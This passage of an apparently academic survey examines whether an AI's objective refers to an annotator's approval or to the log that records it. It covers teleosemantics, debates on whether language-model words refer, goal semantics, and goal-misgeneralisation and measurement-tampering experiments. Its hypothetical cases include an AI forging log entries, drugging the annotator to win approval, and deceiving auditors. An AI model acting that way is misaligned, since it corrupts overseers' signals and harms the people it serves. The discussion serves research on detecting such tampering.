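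Ku had already said that she is a reductionist who holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. Her criteria also answer part of the question, because how far an algorithm compresses a brain's behaviour does not depend on the observer. But the criteria can conflict, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. For example, "it wants entries" may be a shorter description of R, while "it wants approval" makes the system's choices look more rational. What R is about may then depend on the weights chosen.

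### What a symbol was optimised to reflect

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. His theory does not need a complete model of the system's reasoning. It keeps the core of the philosophical theories of selected function but drops their emphasis on biology.

Demski wants a better account of the familiar comparison between beliefs and maps. A paper map has meaning because people draw and read it, but they can give it meaning only because they already have beliefs, which the comparison was supposed to explain. He considers the reply that a map is about whatever territory it fits best, but objects that a map may fit some places by accident and that a false belief spoils the fit. For example, a blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London may have a detailed picture of his surroundings that is wrong throughout.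 One could reply that the man's earlier, more accurate beliefs still tie the picture to the right places, but Demski doubts that they always would.

Information cannot explain the direction of the relation either, because mutual information is symmetric:

I(map; territory) = I(territory; map).

In the noisy chain, R and Lund's judgement each carry 0.76 bits about the other, yet nobody would say that her judgement represents R. Demski explains the difference by asking which of the two is adjusted to match the other. A surveyor who finds a river in the wrong place on a map redraws the map. Training likewise adjusts the network to fit the approvals, not Lund to fit the network.

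That stops being true if the system acts on Lund. An AI that predicts she will approve and then drugs her so that she does has improved the match by changing the territory. Demski allows for this by saying that the map is primarily the part that the optimisation selects. In the drug case the optimisation no longer selects R, so the theory gives no reason to call R an accurate representation of a judgement that the AI produced to match it.

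The theory also separates what a sign is about from what else it reveals. If someone remarks that your hair is a mess, you may infer that he dislikes you, or that he thinks you are close enough friends for a gentle insult. He chose the words only to describe your hair, so that is what they mean. A logged approval also reveals that the key works and that someone is at the desk. But if developers instruct their annotators and correct careless ones, they are selecting key presses to match the annotators' judgements. On Demski's account, the log entry L is then about Lund's judgement, even though it carries more information about the key, and an accidental press therefore produces a false record.

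R is harder to interpret because more than one process shaped it. Demski notes that different groups use words such as "theory" differently, and concludes that we must say whose meaning we are talking about. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) therefore ties each meaning to an agent or an optimisation process. R then means "entry" relative to the training algorithm and "approval" relative to the developers. Selected-function theories usually treat these as competing answers, but Demski can accept both.

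### Endorsing another agent's beliefs

To make the theory precise, Demski must define optimisation. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring it by how much better an agent does, by its own preferences, than we would expect from a baseline. If a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you do not know, the baseline might be a driver who turns at random. Demski objects that to construct this baseline we must remove the friend from our picture of the world and keep everything else, which requires that we already have some way of recognising an agent.

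He starts instead from the relation between two sets of beliefs, P₁ and P₂. P₁ endorses P₂ about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

If the first agent learned that P₂ gives X the probability p, it would adopt that probability. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin toss is even, and then Bob looks at the coin. Alice would now adopt Bob's belief about the coin if she learned it. She only has to think he is better informed than she is, not that he is infallible. Demski says that we see agency in something when we would endorse its conclusions as a way of achieving its goals, and that we see meaning when that goal is accuracy.

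The formula does not determine which link in the chain R is about in the approval example. An observer who knows the noisy chain's error rates could take an active R to be about the log entry, the key closure, the finger movement or the judgement. She would endorse it on each reading, with a probability that falls from 0.99 for the log entry to 0.96 for the judgement.

*Meaning & Agency* explains that the quotation marks stand for a translation of the second agent's state into events that the first agent can think about, and that interpreting the state as a probability is an extra step. The choice between the four readings depends on this translation, and to make it we have to go back to what the state was optimised for.

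Endorsement also depends on what the observer knows. Someone already certain that Lund approved would not lower her confidence to 0.96 on learning that R was active, so she would not endorse R and would see no meaning in it. Demski therefore faces the question "for whom?", as Ku did. When a commenter pointed out that children are agents even though adults do everything more competently, Demski answered that we can take the viewpoint of an observer with less data or computing power, who would find the child's choices informative. We could do the same with R, but we would have to decide how limited the observer should be.

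Another commenter found that endorsement does not always produce a ranking. Demski had expected that if we trust X less than Y, and Y less than Z, we would trust X less than Z. The commenter's counterexample also works for the approval log. Suppose a colleague guesses Lund's verdict correctly three times in four, the log is right 99 times in 100, and an alarm rings exactly when the log is wrong. We would follow the colleague over the alarm, because the alarm alone gives no information about the verdict, and we would follow the log over the colleague. But when the alarm rings, we should reverse what the log shows, so we do not trust the alarm less than the log. Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether another measure would avoid it.

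### The optimiser's mind

Readers of *Teleosemantics!* also questioned its basic idea. One argued that to know what something was optimised to refer to, we have to examine the goals and concepts of whoever optimised it. Those goals and concepts need an explanation too, so the regress that Demski found in the comparison with maps would return. To learn that R is about approval, for instance, we would study the developers' intentions, and then whatever gave those intentions their content.

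The reply in the discussion was that some optimisation does not involve a mind. Demski later traced a chain of optimisation in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. The regress ends with evolution, which has no thoughts to explain. But this does not show that every step passes on the same content. Evolution did not select humans for building approval logs, so whatever makes R about approval must enter the chain later.

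Another question is how any such chain can make a state correct or mistaken. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John take from Dennett the distinction between asking how something came about and asking what it is for. They ask whether what something is for depends on how it came about. Demski's theory requires that it does, since R can be wrong about Lund only if R is for something.

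### Commands and rewards

Another reader pointed out that the theory covers statements and beliefs but leaves out commands and desires, which have the opposite direction of fit. Demski agreed that a full account should cover both. He said the comparison with maps had led him to focus on statements, which he expected to be easier.

This omission is serious for an AI's objective. Demski says meaning arises where something is optimised for accuracy, but training on approvals optimises for reward. A state that registers approval may still qualify, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so training may improve them. A reward model qualifies more easily, since developers train it to predict the annotators' marks. But if R is purely a goal state, it has not been optimised to reflect anything, and on a strict reading it has no content. The theory would have to add that a desire means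 what it has been optimised to bring about, which again leaves a choice between the judgement and the entry.

### The liar's meaning

Lies are a difficult case even for statements. Someone who falsely claims to be very wealthy chooses his words for their effect on the listener, not their accuracy. By Demski's definition, he therefore gives them no meaning, although we would ordinarily say that he means he is wealthy. Demski replies that the words get their meaning from the linguistic community, which corrects misused words and discourages lying. In the later Swampman post, he added that if he says "wire" and means a hose, it is right to say both that he means a hose and that "wire" does not mean hose, because the community is a stronger optimiser than he is.

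He also considered defining a statement's meaning by the belief it is optimised to produce in someone else. That would handle the lie directly, but the listener's belief would then need a meaning too, which would presumably depend on what it communicates to her future self, and so on without end. He worried that such a definition might hardly constrain meaning at all.

An AI trained on approvals resembles the liar in that training selects its sentences for their effect on a judge. If it writes "I have not altered the log", the sentence keeps its usual English meaning, so we can call it false if the log was altered. To call it a lie, we also need to know that the AI represents the log as altered, which requires an account of its internal states. Demski connects this with eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. He suggests treating transparency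 as the question of how to bring AIs into a linguistic community that can police their honesty.

The comparison with "wire" is less helpful for R itself. Two processes shaped R, and it is unclear how to compare their strength. The training algorithm adjusted the network's weights many times, while the developers may have only chosen the data and discarded some failures.

### History or present structure

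Demski had said that his theory would give content even to Swampman, an accidental replica of a person, because we can best understand the replica's thoughts as optimised to match the world. James Diacoumis objected that nothing had optimised them, so Demski was no longer basing content on history. Demski replied that "optimised" has two senses. Something is historically optimised if an optimiser produced it, and structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves some purpose.

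He finds reasons for both. Gas particles somewhere in the universe must occasionally form the pattern "1+1=2", and only the historical sense rules out the pattern having a meaning. If we choose that sense, Swampman's thoughts may lack content when he first appears. But his brain would soon start to correct them as he looked around, and this would count as optimisation. An accidental copy of a trained AI could acquire content in the same way if it continued to learn. A copy whose weights never changed could acquire content only through corrections it made while running.

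The structural sense avoids the regress, because optimising processes can arise by chance and gradually produce better ones. Its drawback, in Demski's view, is that it gives the pattern in the gas a meaning. Diacoumis tried to avoid this by requiring one mechanism that produces a representation and another that uses it. Swampman has both, while the gas has nothing that produced the pattern as a representation. Diacoumis conceded that without history it may be unclear which mechanism using a representation counts. R has several such mechanisms, since it may feed into a prediction of Lund's next verdict, a plan for the next piece of work, and a check on the log.

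Demski calls the search for an original source of purpose, as opposed to a derived one, "somewhat chasing a ghost". A commenter more precisely distinguished original content, which no other content brought about, from intrinsic content, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Content could therefore be intrinsic without being original. For example, the developers' intentions may have led to R, in which case R's content would not be original, but R could still be about Lund even if everyone who knew of it misread it.

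### What each theory must know

The theories differ on what a system's objective is about when its reasoning does not match its training. In the table, the first system reasons about Lund's approval as the cause of the entries and acts accordingly. The second had the same training but considers only the entries when it reasons and acts. The third is an accidental copy of the first.

| System | Ku | Demski, historical sense | Demski, structural sense |
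|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on approvals, reasons about Lund | Her approval | Entries for the algorithm, approval for the developers | Her approval, if that purpose predicts R best |
| Same training, reasons only about entries | Entries | The same as for the first system | Entries, if that purpose predicts R best |
| Accidental copy of the first system | Her approval | Nothing at first | The same as for the first system |

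To apply Ku's theory, we would have to find R inside the system and know how it combines with other states in all kinds of circumstances. We would need the training records only to find out which person the description "whoever actually caused these entries" refers to. To apply Demski's theory in its historical sense, we would need those records and the developers' reasons for choosing the data and keeping the system. We could then say what R was meant to track without examining the network's internals, but we could not predict whether the system will edit the log, because the first two systems have the same history and would behave differently.

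In the structural sense, Demski's theory comes close to Ku's, since on both, R's content depends on which description best explains the system as it is now. Training records would then be evidence about that content, without determining it. Developers who found that the second system forged entries could no longer say that its goal was about Lund's approval and that the system had only malfunctioned. They would have to conclude that training had given it a different goal.

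## What the internal states of language models refer to, 2021–2026

Ku's and Demski's theories apply to agents in general. A language model also has a source of content that the system with a single log lacks. Before rewarding its answers, developers train it to predict text, and the words in that text already refer to things. If the model inherits reference along with the words, it can write about Lund, her key and the log, whatever goals its later training on approvals produces. Philosophers disagree about whether models inherit reference at all, and whether their internal states do so as well as their words.

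### Inherited words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare a model with ants and with a student, Luke. The ants happen to walk in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about Peano, and is false because Gödel proved it. Luke can refer to Peano even if all he knows about him comes from one false sentence, because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano through what Kripke described as a chain of uses. A model that learned from the same sentence may have joined that community too.

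Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string does not determine its referent. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings in the training text have histories connecting them to things. Those histories can fix reference even for a speaker who has no access to them.

This does not show that models refer, because a model might not belong to the community of speakers. Kripke required each speaker to intend to keep the reference she received. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention to use words as the community does might be enough, since a child can have one without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention. In their last example, a man called Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages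 from his brainwaves. If he learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his words refer. The example suggests that reference doesn't require sensory contact, but readers may accept that Izzy's words refer because they assume he has human intentions.

An internalist would say that words mean something only because of the speaker's own mental states, so a history outside the model cannot make up for mental states the model lacks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models lack beliefs about what expressions mean and intentions to communicate. Developers train a model to predict tokens (words or parts of words) at every stage. The paper argues that any implicit beliefs the model has are about correlations between tokens, that any intention it has is to predict a token, and that it does not know that its input contains a question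 or that its output is an answer.

The argument depends on inferring a system's beliefs from the task on which developers train it. That inference is doubtful, because natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people have beliefs about many other things. The internalist has a stronger case for requiring positive evidence of an intention to communicate, since fluent text alone does not provide it.

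*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats truth and reference as parts of the practice of using language, not as relations to things outside it. It also argues that a model is connected to the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can distort the truth. But Luke referred to Peano even though his only information about him was false, which suggests that distortion does not prevent reference.

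Even if a model's words inherit their reference, that may not be enough to determine what its goal is about. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A road sign can name a town without having any internal state about it. Similarly, a model could print "Lund approves", and the sentence could be about Lund even if R was about something else or nothing.

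### Removing the human features

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) applied externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside a system, to neural networks. They imagine a bank whose program, SmartCredit, reads Lucie's financial and social media records and gives her a credit score of 550. The bank then refuses her a mortgage. Inspecting the network's connections can't reveal why the output means that she is a high risk, just as inspecting a banknote's molecules can't reveal what makes it valuable. In both cases the explanation lies in relations to people and the environment.

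Kripke's account, as it stands, doesn't fit SmartCredit. The program never pointed at high risk and named it, and it doesn't intend to use a term with the same reference as anyone else. Cappelen and Dever conclude that existing externalist theories include features specific to humans, and they propose removing those features while keeping the underlying pattern. If they removed too much, only the nearly empty claim that content depends on some relation to the environment would remain.

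To decide how much to remove, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex, who believes he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and thinks that she has traits F, G and H. She has none of them, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If interpreters tried to attribute to Alex as many true beliefs as possible, they would say that his thought was about Ceres. Williamson argues that they should attribute as much knowledge as possible instead. Alex can know by looking that the woman is in front of him, so his thought is about Bea. For AI, Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system, rather than to the system.

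The revised principle does not clearly settle whether to read R as a report on Lund's judgement or on the log. R matches the log more often than her judgement, so people who read it as a report on the log will be wrong less often, but they will learn less about what they probably wanted to know. To apply the principle, we would have to weigh a small number of errors against a difference in how useful the information is.

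Cappelen and Dever use a different theory for each part of the statement that Lucie is a high risk. They use teleosemantics to explain how a state applies "high risk" to Lucie, saying that it does so because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They leave open what gives the state that function. It could be the designers' purpose, whatever promotes the system's own survival (in some sense suited to machines), or the purpose of the people and the system taken together.

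They discuss these options only for that act, but the same choice arises for R. In the table, the designers want Lund's approval, the system survives as long as its log looks good, and Lund and the system together have the purpose of producing good work.

| Source of R's function | Someone forges an entry for bad work, and nobody finds out | A drug makes Lund approve of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' purpose | failure | success |
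| System's own survival | success | success |
| Purpose of people and system together | failure | failure |

The joint purpose handles both cases best, but only because the example assumes that everyone wants good work. If Lund wants to finish early and her employer wants many approvals, it is unclear what purpose they share with the system.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against inferring what a state means from what the system is rewarded for. In another of their examples, a program learns to spot loans that people will not repay. Its developers then penalise each mistake by how much it costs the bank. The program may now be worse at predicting which loans people will repay, but this may no longer be a fault, because it has become a detector of costly defaults. Finally, the developers reward it for the bank's overall financial health. Cappelen and Dever argue that interpreting "yes" as "this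 loan will improve the bank's health" would confuse the property the program detects with the reason it detects that property. If a human adviser said that he looked for loans that would improve the bank's health, the bank would think he was withholding his method.

The same distinction weakens the argument that R must be about the log because training rewarded entries. R might register a confident tone, and training might have strengthened R because confident answers led to entries. The entries would then explain why the system has R, but R wouldn't be about them. Lund's approval explains the entries, but that alone doesn't make it what R is about either.

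### Feedback as a link to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's internal states, and not only its words, could be about things in the world. These states are vectors, or long lists of numbers. They take the problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads to more Chinese words and never to the things they stand for. If a model turns text into vectors and vectors into more text, it is unclear how any vector could be about a dog.

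On one account, a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of learning or selection has given it a function involving that thing. A model trained on text can meet the first requirement, on this view, because people wrote the text while dealing with the world. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

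Researchers have found some of this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which GPT-3, a model trained only on text, was given a few colour words with the numerical codes that screens use for those colours, and could then produce good codes for related words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites similar results from probes, which test whether a property can be read off a model's internal activity, as evidence that this activity refers to things and can be true or false. However, a probe that finds information about Lund's approval will usually find information about the log too, as Dretske's xerox principle implies. Similarity of structure has the problem that Putnam's rearrangements exposed, which is that one set of things can be matched to another in too many ways. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language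 Models?* (2025) accepts that a match alone is not enough, but holds that text-based models may still represent the world if the match plays the right role.

The requirement of a function is harder to meet. A next-token prediction is correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback adds the function of producing true statements. Developers tell annotators to rank responses by norms that include truthfulness, so the training rewards the model partly for matching the facts. On their view, a false statement is then a failure to perform that function, which is what misrepresentation requires.

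Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes the further training as selection among internal states. States that help produce accurate answers survive because they carry information that matters to accuracy. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in a narrow domain. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the pieces' positions, because tracking them improves its predictions.

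A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune an industrial controller until it behaves well, and that in both cases a human judges the success. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, likewise holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Kryszak's objection exposes a gap in the argument, because annotators can reward only what they believe to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a footnote that a representation can be wrong most of the time, as Millikan allowed for the beaver's splash. But real dangers explain why beavers dive, whereas an annotator's mark changes the model in the same way whether her belief is true or false.

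### From statistics to beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns teleosemantics against the claim that models represent the world. Its argument has four steps:

1. People who say that models represent the world often rely on the teleosemantic account, which requires a suitable history of selection. Current models have difficulty meeting that requirement.
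2. The vectors and features of a model that has only learned to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together.
3. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, redirects the representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs.
4. A system may not need representations directed at the world to be competent in dealing with it, at least where the competence is understanding.

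An invented example makes the second step plausible. Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and with "Canberra" 40 per cent of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 has an average loss of

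−0.6 log₂ 0.1 − 0.4 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 2.05 bits.

Training on text favours a model that matches the text over one that represents the capital of Australia correctly. If annotators then mark "Canberra" as correct, fine-tuning favours the true answer. But if they all thought the capital was Sydney, fine-tuning would favour "Sydney" just as strongly, because it adjusts the model towards what the annotators believe, whether or not that is true.

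One reply to the second step uses Coelho Mollo and Millière's board game. If the position of the pieces explains which moves occur together, a model's internal state may help predict moves because it tracks the position. The reply is weaker for Australia, where the text contains the error, although a model might still track the real capital to predict what careful writers write.

The third step may prove too much. A pupil learns about capitals from a teacher who corrects her according to the teacher's own beliefs, so she also learns the teacher's mistakes. Yet her thought is about Canberra, not about the teacher's beliefs about Canberra. A defender could answer that the pupil already has other thoughts about cities from living among them, whereas the model depends on people throughout. Models that control robots depend on people less. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that training for recent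 systems of this kind combines perception with action and the success of that action. Some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help bring about an outcome in the physical world.

The fourth step makes the dispute less urgent for anyone who cares only about competence. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) had already asked whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. But competence doesn't settle what an AI's objective is about. Two systems can be equally good at producing work that Lund likes while only one has a goal about her.

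### The belief, the mark and the standard

"Human beliefs" could mean several things in the approval example. An annotator's belief about Canberra is one cause of her judgement that an answer is good, so it comes before J in the chain:

belief → J → F → K → L → R

If fine-tuning directs R towards her belief, R refers to something inside the person. But the phrase "as expressed through textual data and output annotations" may limit what R refers to to the expressed belief, which would be closer to the mark in the log.

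Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct. Ruyant means "represents" in the sense that a scientific model represents a system, so the proposal does not directly give the content of a goal state, but it does suggest that R could be about a standard rather than the person or the mark. The makers set this standard by choosing the data, writing instructions for annotators and deciding which answers are acceptable, and Lund is only one of the people who apply it.

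The table gives four cases in which Lund marks an answer. It assumes that the makers require answers to be true and polite.

| Case | Does she believe the answer? | Does she mark it as good? | Does it meet the makers' standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and polite, and she recognises it as such | yes | yes | yes |
| False but polite, and it fools her | yes | yes | no |
| False, and she presses the key by accident | no | yes | no |
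| True but rude, so she follows her instructions and rejects it | yes | no | no |

Her belief and her approval differ in the case of the rude answer, so training can work against her belief even when nobody has made a mistake. In all four cases the update follows the mark. The selection argument therefore supports the annotation over the belief, just as it supported the log over the judgement. If R gets its function from its makers' purposes, as in a design history, their standard is the better candidate.

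With many annotators, there may be no single belief for R to be about. Suppose seven out of ten prefer answer A to answer B, and Lund is one of the three who prefer B. Under the usual formula for a reward model, the scores that fit best satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The figure of 0.85 summarises a group, and no individual annotator has a belief that corresponds to it. A system that follows it will give the answer that Lund likes less. The group's pattern of preferences, in which Lund has one vote out of ten, is thus another candidate.

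Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's content is partly or wholly alien, because its training and conditions of success differ so much from ours. R might then track a mixture of politeness, length, accuracy and annotators' habits that English has no word for. "Approval" would be our nearest translation, and it could be a good guide to R as long as these features occurred together.

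### The form of a goal and what satisfies it

The theories above mostly concern states that register something. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses goals directly. It borrows the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. For example, "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event.

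In reinforcement learning, Abel and Ho treat the reward function as the form of a goal. They propose that rewards get their meaning from preferences over behaviour, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank an agent's possible behaviours in the same order. For example, suppose a system does a fixed number of pieces of work, and a log records a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection. Changing those rewards to 13 and 3 would leave every ranking, and therefore the goal, the same.

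Some preferences have no reward function of the usual kind, in which each reward depends only on the present situation. Suppose a system writes one report every morning and one every evening. Lund accepts either British or American spelling but wants the two reports to match. Let m and e be the rewards for the morning and evening reports. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their combined score would be higher too. But

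(m_British + e_British) + (m_American + e_American) = (m_British + e_American) + (m_American + e_British),

so it cannot be. Abel and Ho report a general theorem that every finite environment of the standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that no such reward function can separate from the rest. In the example, the developers could solve the problem by letting the evening's reward depend on the morning's spelling. Otherwise, even a secure log and a careful annotator would not be enough to specify what Lund wants.

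Ranking behaviour also shows when a goal about Lund and a goal about the log have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense. The probabilities below are invented.

| Policy | Chance that Lund approves | Chance that the log shows approval |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hasty work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hasty work and an edit to the log | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the system cannot edit the log, both goals rank careful work above hasty work, so they are the same goal by the test of preferences over behaviour. Once the system can edit the log, the goal about Lund still ranks careful work first, but the goal about the log ranks the edit first. The meaning of a reward function in this sense therefore depends on which behaviours we compare.

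Two goals can rank every available policy the same way and still be satisfied by different things. One goal might be about Lund's approval and the other about the approval of the stranger who judged every item as she did. If Lund and the stranger ever disagreed, only one of the goals would be satisfied.

Preferences over behaviour are not the only possible semantics for goals, and Abel and Ho expect other reasonable choices. They mention classical planning, an older approach in AI, in which a goal is typically a condition on states of affairs. A planner's goal might have the form

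approved(Lund, report 12).

This structure has parts, and the planner can combine it with other goals and with new information. If "Lund" refers to Lund and "approved" refers to her judgement, the goal is satisfied when she judges the report good, but if "approved" refers to an entry under her name, the goal is satisfied when the entry exists. The structure is the same in both cases, so a researcher who found one like it inside a trained system would still need a theory of reference to determine what its parts refer to.

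### The word "user" and a goal about the user

Suppose developers train a chat model on ratings from Lund and other annotators, and Weber later uses it. The model writes, "I want the user to be satisfied." If the model's words inherit their reference from English speakers, "the user" refers to Weber, because those speakers use the phrase for whoever is using the system. On this view, the phrase refers to him even if the model has no goals.

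The word "user" can inherit its referent from earlier English speakers, but the goal state R does not inherit one as easily, because nobody used R before training produced it. R could acquire a referent from a concept that the model learned along with the word. But as with "approval", the model's correct use of the word does not show which concept R contains.

The people involved have also changed since training, when the marks came from annotators who did not include Weber. R could be about the current user, what the annotators liked, or the standard they applied. Suppose Weber wants a blunt answer, while the annotators preferred answers with several warnings. A system with a goal about the current user has reason to leave the warnings out, while one with a goal about the annotators' preferences has reason to include them. A behavioural test could distinguish the two systems even if they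 described their goals identically. If Weber asks what they want, both can answer that they want the user to be satisfied. "The user" refers to Weber in both answers, but only the first system has a goal that his satisfaction would fulfil.

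## Experiments that separate the person from the signal, 2022–2026

Training offers no test like the one with Weber's blunt answer as long as Lund's approval and the log entries agree. Suppose an observer compares two hypotheses about R, one that it is a goal about Lund's approval and one that it is a goal about log entries. Each time the system acts, she updates her odds by

new odds = old odds × P(action | goal about Lund) / P(action | goal about the log).

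When approval and entries always come together, the same actions serve both goals, so the ratio is 1 and even ten thousand such actions do not change her odds.

She needs a case in which the two differ. Suppose the system can either do careful work that nobody will log, or do hasty work and forge an entry. With a goal about Lund, it does the careful work nine times in ten. With a goal about the log, it does so one time in ten. Seeing it do the careful work once then multiplies her odds that the goal is about Lund by 9. But the test also depends on the system recognizing that the two differ. Suppose a log-seeking system has only an even chance of detecting that the careful work won't be logged, and does that work nine times in ten when it fails to detect this. It then does the careful work half the time overall, and the factor falls from 9 to 1.8. For a related reason, Yudkowsky's toy demonstration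 required a system that could deceive its own senses.

Researchers can also look inside a system or read what it writes about itself. A probe may show that a network's activity carries information about Lund's verdict that the log alone could not have supplied, and altering that activity may show whether the information steers behaviour. But if approvals and entries agreed in every example used to train the probe, researchers are guessing when they call its output "approval", so probes also need cases where the two differ. A model's own account may include reasons that no single action reveals, and it shows which concepts the model can use. The account is weaker evidence about which concept the model's goal contains, because training has also shaped what the model says.

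### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) reported some of the earliest experiments of this type. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

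Success rates alone can hide the failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50 per cent. An agent that runs to the right will often touch a coin on the way, and the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran past coins without turning back for them.

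A few separating cases during training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Developers who train on approvals cannot simply copy this remedy. When the researchers moved the coin away from the wall, the reward still followed the coin, because the game calculates the reward from the coin itself. If developers make the log differ from what Lund actually approved, the reward follows the log, and a second record of her approval would have the same problem.

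It is also unclear whether the agent was pursuing the wall instead of the coin, or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to those estimates. If R is a state of the critic, the wall is a better candidate for its object than the coin, but the part of the system that chooses actions did not aim for the wall. Such a system may therefore have no single goal.

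In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training had specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows that this agent had learned to follow colour, but not that it made a mistake.

Behaviour can also help show whether a system has a goal at all. The same paper compares two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: the agent was trying to reach some square, or it was following a fixed set of responses. Each explanation's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the path, so a lower score is better. For an agent that went to where its target used to be, the goal-based explanation scored 14.1 and the fixed-response explanation 30. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere,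 they scored 72 and 69 respectively. The method therefore classifies the first agent as pursuing the wrong goal and the second as pursuing none. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### The missing diamond

The coin experiments separate two visible things, whereas *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which every measurement of an outcome is positive but the outcome has not occurred. The paper introduces four sets of examples. In the simplest, short computer programs describe a vault that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run some code, and the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock,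 while the protector has rewritten the code so that the vault reports a diamond's shine and prints "Diamond".

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements and then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond. They gave it 5,000 easy examples in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones in which they might not be. Of the harder ones, 40 per cent were real positives, with a diamond and three positive measurements, and 10 per cent were fake positives. They did not give the detector the true answers for the harder examples. This raises the same problem as the three logs, because "all three measurements are positive" fits every easy example as well as "the diamond is there" does.

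They scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One technique trained a probe to recognise examples in which the measurements contradicted each other, since a contradiction suggests a failed attempt at tampering. Another removed from the model's internal activity the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left.

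Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond examples, though none matched a detector trained on the true answers. Results were worse on stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditor. Looking for evidence of tampering worked best on these stories but was far from perfect, and some simple methods tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. No technique came close to the detector trained on true answers when the examples were computer functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong.

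Where a technique works, the model's internal activity must carry some information that distinguishes real positives from fake ones, but that information may be about tampering rather than the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded from their final test the cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, because they were willing to accept a detector for either diamonds or tampering. In the approval example, the corresponding case is a forged entry for work that Lund approves of. A state about her approval should be active in that case, but a state that means "no tampering" should not. The benchmark also provides no direct evidence about goals, because the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples by hand and did not train an AI to do it.

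### The usual reason

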